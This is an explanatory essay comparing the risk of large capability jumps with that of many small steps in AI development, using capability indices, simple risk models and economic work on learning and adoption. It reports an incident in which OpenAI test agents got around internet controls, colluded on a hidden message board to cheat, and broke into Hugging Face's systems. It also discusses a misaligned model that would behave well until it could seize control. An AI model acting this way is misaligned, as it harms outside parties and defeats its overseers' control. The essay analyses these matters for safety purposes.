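# Large Jumps and Small Steps in AI Capability: Which Is Riskier?

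## What is a capability jump, and how does it differ from fast progress?

A capability jump is an unusually large gain in ability between one AI model and the next. AI companies train a model, test it, release it or keep it for their own staff, and some months later have a better one. The size of the improvement varies widely, and many researchers think the large ones are more dangerous. A developer could go from its current model to a much more capable one in a single step or through several models in between. The final system would have the same capabilities either way, but people who hold this view expect more to go wrong with the single step.

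In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that matches the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They argue that abrupt jumps across many tasks create risks that are harder to mitigate than those from smooth gains. Their extreme case is a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They think a major problem that nobody foresaw would very likely emerge after such a step.

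Capability here means what an AI system can do, as shown by tests or by its effects on real work. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Capability is separate from alignment, the degree to which a system pursues the aims its developers intended. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though it has information showing that they are wrong. Oversight means checking and correcting a system's behaviour, by people or with the help of other models. It gets harder the more the system's capability exceeds that of whoever is checking it, and a large jump can create that gap all at once.

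Judging the size of a jump requires a scale, usually a capability index, which combines many tests into a single score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other things people care about may not rise at the same rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that AI agents could complete on their own, so a steady rise in points meant exponential growth in task length.

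The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the move from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the move from 85 to 100, because modelling assumptions set the intervals. Epoch AI also concedes that a single number oversimplifies. Two careful people using different scales could therefore disagree about which of two steps was larger without either being mistaken.

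### Step size, speed, trend and inputs

People use "jump", "discontinuity" and "fast progress" almost interchangeably, and this causes a lot of confusion, because four different quantities are in play.

The size of a step is the difference in capability between a model and the one before it. The speed of progress is the capability gained per unit of time, regardless of how many models it took. Progress can speed up without any unusually large step. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of tasks that AI systems can reliably complete used to double every seven months, and by mid-2026 it was doubling roughly every four months. A series of ordinary steps could produce that acceleration if the releases came closer together.

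Anthropic's chief executive also worries about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. (Anthropic's earlier piece used that term only for a system that designs its own successor with no human help.) Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits. A limit on average speed would not by itself cap the size of a step, because a company that trained one model every three years could obey the limit and still take an enormous step.

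The terms used for AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, also mostly describe speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, with a slow one taking decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Neither definition depends on how much more capable each model is than the last, so a fast takeoff could consist of hundreds of tiny steps.

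The third quantity is departure from trend. The standard way to size it comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, part of a project that looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology. The unit is years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived ahead of time:

discontinuity = (gain since the last data point ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years since the last data point

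Suppose a record rose by two units a year until it reached 600 units five years ago, and a new invention now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of 100 years or more large, and adds "robust" when the new point clearly breaks with a well-established trend.

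Estimating that earlier rate takes a good deal of judgment. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which also fits the earlier ships. Someone also has to decide when to redraw the trend after a surprise, and AI Impacts does so only after two discontinuities in a row. Because of the subtraction at the end of the formula, the discontinuity is zero if nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives in a day.

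The same arithmetic works for AI models, in months instead of decades. A comment on the post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, earlier Claude models had followed a line that rose about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so the model was about five months early. On a separate index of cyberattack skills, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts the same model around seven months ahead. Both figures are below the ten-year threshold AI Impacts uses for reporting a jump, but it chose that threshold for things like bridges and cathedrals. Five months is a long time in AI, where the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months.

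Shah and colleagues base their safety plan on approximate continuity, the assumption that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They deliberately assume nothing about calendar time. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance of a large jump in capability over calendar time if AI systems take over AI research, but the assumption would still hold because research effort would have shot up too. The assumption would fail if developers added the usual modest amount of computing power and effort and got far more capability than such an increase had ever brought before. A radically new training method might do this, though Shah and colleagues think it unlikely.

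They think surprises are tolerable if a model does not go from incapable to reliable at a task in one jump, if surprises are rare enough to deal with at reasonable expense, and if each is confined to a narrow skill. When a surprise is that narrow, the system's other weaknesses will probably still stop it from carrying out a complex plan.

Whether progress appears to jump can depend on the input it is plotted against. Researchers often use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. On that measure, a new algorithm counts as more input, so much of the jump it causes disappears from the graph. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* makes a similar point about the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero, whose leap looks much less pronounced when plotted against learning effort instead of time.

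The same essay distinguishes a cliff from a very steep slope. On a slope, there will be moderately capable systems that developers can study, including some that try to deceive people and are bad at it. One commenter asked what practical use the distinction has if an AI climbs from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours. The reply was that developers could still stop partway if oversight was quick enough to notice. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports the commenter's concern. It says that a feedback loop in which each step is only a little faster than the last is not strictly a discontinuity, but if it sped up enough, it would look much like one to the people living through it. So the in-between systems have to last for at least the response time, which is how long people need to test a model, learn from it and adjust their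 safeguards.

### Three routes to the same score

An invented example shows how the four quantities can vary separately. Suppose a developer's best model scores 150 on a capability index. For years the company has produced a new model every three months, each 2.5 points better than the last, or ten points a year. Each gain took a doubling of inputs. Here are three ways it could reach 170.

| Route from 150 to 170 | Largest step | Average speed | Ahead of the old trend on arrival |
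| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One jump, after two years without a new model | 20 points | 10 points a year | 0 months |
| Eight steps over two years | 2.5 points | 10 points a year | 0 months |
| Eight steps over two months | 2.5 points | 120 points a year | 22 months |

The first two routes take the same time and differ only in step size. AI Impacts' formula gives zero for the single jump, because 20 points would have taken two years at the old rate, and two years have passed. Yet the step is eight times as large as any the company took before, and there was never a model between 150 and 170 to examine. For the safety claim, a jump therefore has to mean a step much larger than recent steps would predict, since a trend plotted against time can miss such a step entirely.

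The two eight-step routes, by contrast, have identical steps but differ in speed and departure from trend. The departure is hard to judge because the trend itself would change. Each of the first two weekly models arrives almost three months early, but under AI Impacts' rule the analyst would then draw a new, steeper trend, and the remaining six would look normal.

The single jump and the two-month sprint differ in step size, speed and departure from trend. If the jump had come after two months instead of two years, it would have matched the sprint in speed and arrived 22 months early too, so the two would differ only in step size.

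All three routes so far yield the same 2.5 points per doubling of inputs. Eight doublings multiply the inputs by 256, whether the developer spreads them over two years, fits them into two months or puts them all into one gigantic project. The gigantic project doesn't violate approximate continuity, because that assumption only covers what happens when inputs rise gradually. Still, the developer could have forecast a score of 170 before training began and prepared for it. If a new training method instead delivered all 20 points from a single doubling, the jump would be just as large and come on the same day, but a forecast based on inputs would have been 152.5. Any tests and safeguards the developer had ready would be for a model of about that strength.

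### Who sees the jump

The example left out the fact that people rarely all see the same series of models. Suppose the company follows the eight-step route over two years but releases only the eighth model. Its engineers have worked with every version and see only small steps. The public goes straight from 150 to 170, as do rival firms, software maintainers and most government bodies unless the company gave them earlier access.

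Something like this already happens on a smaller scale. Anthropic surveyed its research staff in March 2026 about how much more they got done with Mythos Preview, and its charts mark internal access to the model and its later release as separate events. Even that release was not open to the public. *Claude Mythos*, a review of Anthropic's report on its tests, explains that the company at first withheld the model because it would have given attackers a stock of unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. Claude Opus 4.7 came out afterwards, about one point above the old trend line. A customer with access to Opus but not to Mythos Preview would have seen an ordinary step in the same months that Anthropic's researchers saw a jump.

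Outsiders often can't even tell when these internal steps happen. Willison (2026) noticed a chart on which AI spending per researcher roughly quadrupled between late July and the end of August, and could only guess that OpenAI's staff had just gained access to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Sarma and colleagues point out that hidden progress also affects definitions of takeoff, since Bostrom's and Christiano's can lead to different conclusions if capability rises rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys the results.

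Which observer matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that a model deceives its testers, the relevant step is the one those testers face, and a company can keep it small by examining every internal version. But months of careful internal work may do nothing to shrink the step that hospitals face when criminals use a model to break into their systems. The two steps aren't fully independent, since Shah and colleagues value gradual release partly because a model's many users are likely to discover abilities that its developer overlooked. A company can also create the opposite mismatch by making one large jump in private and then releasing a series of deliberately weakened versions. The public would get small steps, but the company's staff would have to check a model far more capable than any they had handled before.

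## When does one large step cost more than several small ones?

A large step will usually carry more risk than a small one, but that doesn't settle anything, because the alternative to a large step is a whole series of small ones, each with a risk of its own. To compare them, let C(s) be the expected harm from a step of size s. If the harm in question is a catastrophe of fixed severity, its probability is enough to measure it. A developer that makes a total gain D in one step incurs C(D). A developer that makes the same gain in N equal steps incurs C(D/N) each time, or N·C(D/N) altogether. The jump is worse only if

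C(D) > N · C(D/N)

Dividing both sides by D gives the condition that the jump causes more harm per unit of capability gained than a small step does.

A simple way to model the harm from a step of size s is C(s) = k·s^p, where k sets the overall level of harm and p sets how steeply harm rises with size. One jump of size D then does k·D^p of harm. A series of N equal steps covering the same distance does N·k·(D/N)^p = k·D^p·N^(1−p), so the jump is N^(p−1) times as harmful as the series.

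A developer can make a gain of eight units at once or one unit at a time. If a step's harm is proportional to its size raised to the power p, the value of p determines which route is more harmful. If p is 2, doubling a step's size quadruples its harm, and the single jump does eight times as much harm as the eight small steps combined. If p is 1, both routes do the same harm. If p is ½, the eight steps together do nearly three times as much harm as the jump. This would happen if most of the danger came from a model being new and the size of the step added only a little.

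One large jump is more dangerous than several small ones that add up to the same gain only if harm grows more than proportionally with step size. It might grow that way if a large step brings many unfamiliar problems at once or makes a model far more capable than whoever or whatever checks it, but nobody has measured how harm scales with step size.

### A fixed risk for every new model

Every new model probably carries some risk however little it improves on the last. Someone may make a mistake in training, steal a copy or set up the safeguards wrongly. If c stands for this fixed risk, the cost of a step becomes C(s) = c + k·s^p, and the total for N steps is

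total = N·c + k·D^p·N^(1−p)

With p above 1, more steps raise the first term and lower the second, so the best number lies somewhere in between. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

best N = D · (k(p−1)/c)^(1/p)

The best step size is the total distance, D, divided by the best number of steps. D cancels out, so a developer with further to go should take more steps of the same size.

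For example, the invented developer went from 150 to 170 on a capability index, and its ordinary step was 2.5 points. If one unit is 2.5 points, D is 8. Let c and k both be 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative and don't measure how dangerous real models are.

| Number of equal steps | Total risk if p = 2 | Total risk if p = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 1.0% |
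| 4 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 16 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 32 | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 64 | 6.5% | 7.2% |

With p at 2, eight steps are best and carry about a quarter of the risk of a single jump. Sixty-four steps carry the same risk as the jump, because the developer takes the fixed risk sixty-four times. With p at 1, the single jump is the least risky, since splitting it adds fixed risk without reducing any other risk.

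One step and eight steps are equally risky when p is about 1.3. At 1.2, harm still grows more than proportionally with step size, yet the single jump carries a 1.31% risk and the eight steps carry 1.6%. Two steps would be slightly less risky than either, at 1.26%. So two people can agree that large steps are disproportionately dangerous and still disagree about whether a company should train more models on the way to the same level of capability.

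### Steps that come too fast to learn from

The table assumes that people finish learning from each model before the next one arrives. Suppose instead that all eight models arrive within one response time. The people dealing with the eighth model then know only what they had learned before the first, so for them it is a single step of eight units, with a risk of 0.1 × 8², or 6.4%. The company also takes the fixed risk of training a model eight times, which adds 0.8%. The total is 7.2%, higher than the 6.5% from making the jump with a single model.

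More generally, if R response times fit into the climb, and R is no larger than N, the total is

total = N·c + k·D^p·R^(1−p)

For the developer that released a model every three months for two years, the risk is 1.6% if people can respond within three months. It rises to 2.4% if they need six months, because the models then effectively arrive in pairs, and to 4.0% if they need a year. The developer that released the same eight models in two months has a risk of 7.2% for any response time of two months or longer.

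Treating learning as all or nothing is too harsh, because people learn something even from a week with a new model. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects most of the learning to come early. Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on its precursors. Bostrom assumes that once they have the real system, safety progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months and fast for perhaps a year after that, and then returns diminish. Under many of the settings Bostrom tries, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years once AGI exists. Under some, speeding up before then is also worthwhile, because the productive period starts sooner.

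That would be a reason to move quickly and then stop, which is nearly the opposite of spacing the steps evenly. But Bostrom weighs the danger from AI against the deaths of people now alive from ageing and disease, so delay does harm from the start. His model also assumes a single launch for simplicity, although he expects its main considerations to apply to gradual deployment too. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* puts more weight on having enough time at every stage to make the next one safe, and holds that this time would still matter even if AI systems did most of the safety research.

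### Time spent and distance covered

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates two kinds of risk that bear on the number of steps. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, the chance that an asteroid hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this transition risk, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes. Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group discussion of the book, this was a big reason Bostrom was uneasy about fast progress in computer hardware.

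Several economic models from 2026 apply the distinction to AI companies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose AI advances from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually everything. It represents danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month of irreversibly losing control, given that this hasn't happened yet. State hazard accrues for every month an AI model is in use, while step hazard accrues for every unit of capability gained, no matter how fast the company gains it.

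In the terms used above, Gan's step hazard has a p of 1, so splitting the same advance into more or fewer steps doesn't by itself change the total step hazard. Slowing down adds months of state hazard, but it helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime and lowers the hazard of every later model. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a slower company reaches each level with more safety knowledge but spends more months there, so the delay is worth it only if the added knowledge reduces the hazard by more than the extra months increase it.

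In Gan's scenario, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A company could instead put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow the same full-speed path month for month. This lowers the chance to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough to keep the plan within Gan's limits on monthly risk and delay. The scenario rests on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody knows how productive safety research is. But if Gan is right about the proportional hazard, the size of the steps matters much less than what people learn before taking them.

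State risk can also make small steps more dangerous. The invented developer that jumps after two years stays at its old level until then, while the gradual developer uses stronger models along the way. Suppose each unit of capability above the starting level adds 0.02 percentage points of risk per quarter. The gradual developer spends a quarter at each of the seven levels in between, which adds 28 × 0.02, or 0.56 points. With p at 2, its total risk rises from 1.6% to about 2.2%, still far below the jump's 6.5%. The added risk would have to be nearly nine times as large before the jump became safer.

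### When risk rises with speed

Some economists argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the current level of technology. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there, so a sudden jump avoids the risk from every level it skips. In one example that also includes government spending on safety, a jump equivalent to ten years of progress raises the chance of long-term survival by roughly 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%.

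This conclusion follows because the model omits any danger from the leap itself. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier version, objected that an instant leap to the end of economic growth would be almost risk-free in the model, whereas the commenter expected it to be very dangerous.

The 2024 version does examine risks that come from the act of advancing. It lets the hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The rest of the mathematics is familiar. In a stripped-down version, a society covers a distance D in T years at a constant speed of D/T, with a yearly hazard of k times the speed to the power ζ. Over the whole period that adds up to

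total = T · k · (D/T)^ζ = k·D^ζ·T^(1−ζ)

This is the earlier formula with years in place of steps. If ζ is above 1, going faster raises the total risk. If it equals 1, speed makes no difference, as when someone has to pull the trigger a set number of times in Russian roulette and can only choose how quickly. Below 1, going faster is safer. A constant state risk would add the same amount every year, just as the fixed risk per model adds the same amount at every step. With that risk included and ζ above 1, there is a safest speed for the same reason there is a best number of steps. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

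Their power applies to speed, though, not to step size. When models arrive faster than people can respond, the effective step is the speed of progress multiplied by the response time. Doubling the speed then doubles the step people face, even if each new model is only a tiny improvement.

Policy also affects the answer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if a government is making the best possible trade-off between consumption and safety, a brief acceleration can reduce total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. Part of the reason is that a single safety measure may cover several dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against accidents at any number of biology laboratories, whether they run their experiments at the same time or one after another, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't consider this part of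 their paper a thorough study, and they concede that bad policy could weaken or reverse the benefit they find from acceleration.

### Adjustment and learning

Economists have long studied a similar problem in how firms invest. If the cost of installing machines rises more than proportionally with the number installed at once, a firm does best to spread the work out. But if every round of installation also means closing the factory for a day, the firm has a reason to make many changes together. Standard models of these adjustment costs give both results, the first corresponding to p above 1 and the second to the fixed risk c. A firm facing both kinds of cost will avoid both a single huge overhaul and constant tiny changes, which suggests some care is needed with the word "gradual".

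Unlike AI developers, firms usually know roughly how much an adjustment will cost. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly different sectors should adopt a technology while society is still learning about its harms. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, sectors should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Without regulation, firms that don't bear all the damage won't adopt the technology at the best rate.

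The answer depends heavily on how society learns about harms. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) takes up the same question and often reaches the opposite answer. If people discover harms mainly by using AI in the real world, faster adoption reveals those harms sooner. The argument is stronger when people can undo the adoption. A summary in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* concludes that a pause is only as useful as what people learn during it, unless they are very worried about the harms.

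Both models concern how widely people use a technology, so neither estimates the danger of a more capable AI model. They do show that the response time is partly a choice. A company that trains eight AI models and leaves each one unused for three months has spaced its steps well but learned almost nothing.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that all steps can be measured in one unit. Changing the scale can change p, so an estimate of p means little unless the scale is stated. Capability is also hard to compare with people's ability to control it, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that neither has an agreed single scale.

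The calculation also assumes that the risks of separate steps are independent and adds them up. Adding them introduces little error when the risks are small. Eight independent risks of 0.2% total 1.59%, and simple addition gives 1.6%. Assuming independence can cause a much larger error. If the same hidden flaw would cause a disaster either at the first step or never, the total risk over eight steps is still only 0.2%. If each model passes its flaws on to the next, later steps may be more dangerous than their size suggests.

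Each step also affects the timing of the next, because each model helps with the research that produces its successor. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, roughly estimate that since coding agents arrived, each extra point on the capability index has made AI research about 9% more productive. They calculate that 15% would be enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Even below that threshold, if a developer plans evenly spaced steps, the later ones may arrive early, so that several fall within a single response time.

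Finally, the risk of a step in this formula depends only on its size, so moving from 150 to 155 is as risky as moving from 165 to 170, which few people would accept. The baseline in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) splits the total hazard evenly between state and step, and puts three quarters of it in the second half of the capability range. Letting k rise with the capability level partly corrects the formula. With p at 2 and the fixed risk unchanged, a fourfold rise in k halves the best step size, so a developer should take smaller steps as its models become more dangerous.

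If the danger of a step depends on the capability level where it starts, the data can seem to show that large jumps are riskier when they aren't. Suppose that every five points on the capability index double the length of tasks a model can complete, and that each step adds danger in proportion to the hours gained. Starting from one-hour tasks, a five-point step adds one hour, while a twenty-point step takes the model to sixteen hours and adds fifteen. The larger step is four times the size and adds fifteen times the danger, which suggests a p of nearly 2 and a strong case for splitting the jump. But four successive five-point steps add one, two, four and eight hours, which also total fifteen, so splitting the jump doesn't reduce the danger. The case against jumps requires evidence that a large step is more dangerous than all the smaller steps covering the same range combined, rather than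 just more dangerous than one small step from the same starting point.

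## Do small steps let developers learn from mistakes in time?

The usual reason for preferring several small steps to one large step over the same range is that people can learn along the way. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers improve their safety methods largely by seeing them fail.
2. A model's failures resemble those of the next, slightly more capable model.
3. People can survive the weaker model's failures and recover from them.
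4. They have time to understand a failure and fix its cause before the next model arrives.

A jump undermines the second and third premises. A developer that goes straight from 150 to 170 on a capability index has seen only the failures of the weaker model, which may not have been capable of the failures that matter at 170. If one of those failures occurs, it will first occur in a system strong enough to do serious damage. The fourth premise depends more on the speed of progress than on the size of the steps.

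### Planning to learn from each model

OpenAI changed its approach to safety when it stopped expecting a jump. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says the company used to picture AGI as a moment when its systems would suddenly go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

If a jump is coming, developers can only practise for it, so they should treat today's models with far more caution than their apparent power calls for. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it initially withheld for fear of malicious use. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, which includes releasing it and watching what happens. OpenAI thinks this difference explains why people disagreed about releasing ChatGPT. Those who expected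 a jump thought the release was bad for AGI safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw an opportunity to learn.

OpenAI describes insights from earlier models, or from different training methods, as useful but not definitive for future models. So a small step in capability could still bring unfamiliar failures if the developer has changed how it trains its models.

*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that "continuous" doesn't mean "gradual". MIRI is a nonprofit that wants companies to stop racing to build superintelligence, though the researcher who wrote the response wasn't speaking for the whole institute. OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years, and being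 able to predict an upheaval on that scale doesn't make it safe.

The MIRI reply is a good objection to the premise that people will have enough time, but it is slightly unfair to OpenAI. It treats the whole transformation as taking a few years, while OpenAI only said when the transformation would begin.

In its reply, MIRI also questions whether people could survive the mistakes. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help work out how to align superintelligence. According to MIRI, pushing AI toward the point where it could do that also pushes it toward the point where it could cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows where those two points are, how far apart they are, or whether they are different. MIRI concludes that before running its experiment, OpenAI should have to show that it won't kill everyone. It adds that researchers can also learn about stronger models scientifically without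 building them, by predicting dangers from theory and past observation.

Google DeepMind uses continuity to limit what its safety methods have to achieve. Shah and colleagues conclude from it that developers can keep testing their approach as models improve, and so catch mistaken assumptions that only show up at higher levels of capability. They also conclude that the approach only has to work on systems that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale. The plan therefore postpones work on the novel risks of superintelligence, and this delay would be reckless if the next training run might produce a superintelligent system.

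For severe harms, Shah and colleagues want developers to prepare before there is clear evidence of the dangerous capability, so developers have to learn from tests and lesser failures rather than from catastrophes. Because progress could be very fast even in small steps, AI may have to do more of the safety work itself.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they then broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and they did it mainly to cheat on the tests. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, running with weaker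 safeguards than OpenAI gives its public models.

Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents running in separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents refused to take part.

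The incident tests the argument for small steps fairly well, because smaller failures of the same kind came first. OpenAI later found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. An agent left the first note for other agents on May 12, and another got onto the internet without permission on May 26. The damage was also survivable, since the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customers and products were unaffected.

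OpenAI also had time to act but didn't use it well. One of its teams noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Their repairs happened to erase it, the tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had built another.

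OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitors after the incident with these behaviours in mind. But OpenAI was already running monitors on much of its other work, and not on these tests. Small steps gave OpenAI a chance to learn from minor failures, but to use that chance it needed people who would recognise those failures and had the authority to stop the tests.

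Amodei argued that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei was arguing for slower progress, but the same comparison shows how a jump could go wrong. Suppose OpenAI had skipped its mid-2026 models and gone straight to one as capable as those Amodei feared. If the same training faults had produced the same behaviour, the company would have discovered those faults in a swarm that could do far more harm.

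It is hard to know whether a stronger model would have behaved the same way. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A more capable model might have solved some of them honestly and had less reason to cheat. But OpenAI has found that its models cheat in more complex ways as they become more capable.

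In response to the incident, OpenAI quarantined the main model and paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions.

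METR wanted the whole industry to learn from such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR asked companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR had recently documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Amodei gave the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for proposing to slow the whole field down.

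If small steps let developers learn from mistakes, we would expect improvements like these. But these improvements mostly address the failure OpenAI has already seen, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble it.

Developers may also learn little from very weak models. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes developers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two with them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, small steps are most valuable when models already misbehave in recognisable ways but can't yet cause a catastrophe.

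### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that practice on weaker systems leaves the central problem unsolved. They divide AI development into a period when AI can't kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals, and a later period when it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. The book's *A Closer Look at Before and After* explains that developers have to align AI in the first period, and the alignment must then hold in the second, where they could never thoroughly test it. Yudkowsky calls the first attempt under those conditions the first critical try. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) says the problem would be solvable in principle, given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

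Even when capability grows in small steps, models still cross the point at which they could seize control. Suppose the invented developer's models reach that point at 163 on the index. On the gradual route, the last model below it scores 162.5 and the next scores 165. The two may do almost equally well on every test, but only the second would succeed if it attempted a takeover. A misaligned model that understood this could behave perfectly at 162.5 and attack at 165. So at this step, the premise that one model's failures resemble the next one's may be false, and the premise that people can survive those failures certainly is.

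The book's online supplement compares the problem to choosing a dictator. To learn whether a co-worker named Bob would abuse power over a country, someone could first make him the mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople can still beat Bob up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, developers could try to fool a weak AI into believing that it has a chance to take over, but an AI that falls for this differs from one capable enough to recognise a real opportunity.

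Yudkowsky questions whether developers learn enough from earlier systems, not whether they learn at all. His *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) illustrates this concern with space probes. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked and built up over eleven months in space, then exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had experience from earlier probes, good theories of physics and chemistry, and vacuum chambers for testing, but they couldn't fully reproduce those eleven months on Earth.

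Engineers could correct mistakes on the Viking 1 lander after launch by sending software updates from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update to fix a battery problem, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Developers would face a similar problem with an AI that could resist correction, because the flaw they needed to fix would also stop them from fixing it.

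None of this favours a jump, since a jump crosses the threshold too. In the example, the gradual developer has evidence from a model at 162.5 before it crosses, while the developer that jumps has evidence only from 150. The gradual developer's first model past the threshold also exceeds it by two points instead of seven. But the gradual developer builds three models past the threshold, at 165, 167.5 and 170, and all of them have to be safe. Smaller steps therefore give developers better evidence before the crossing, but they can't provide a survivable test of what a model does once it can take over.

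### Can earlier behaviour predict later behaviour?

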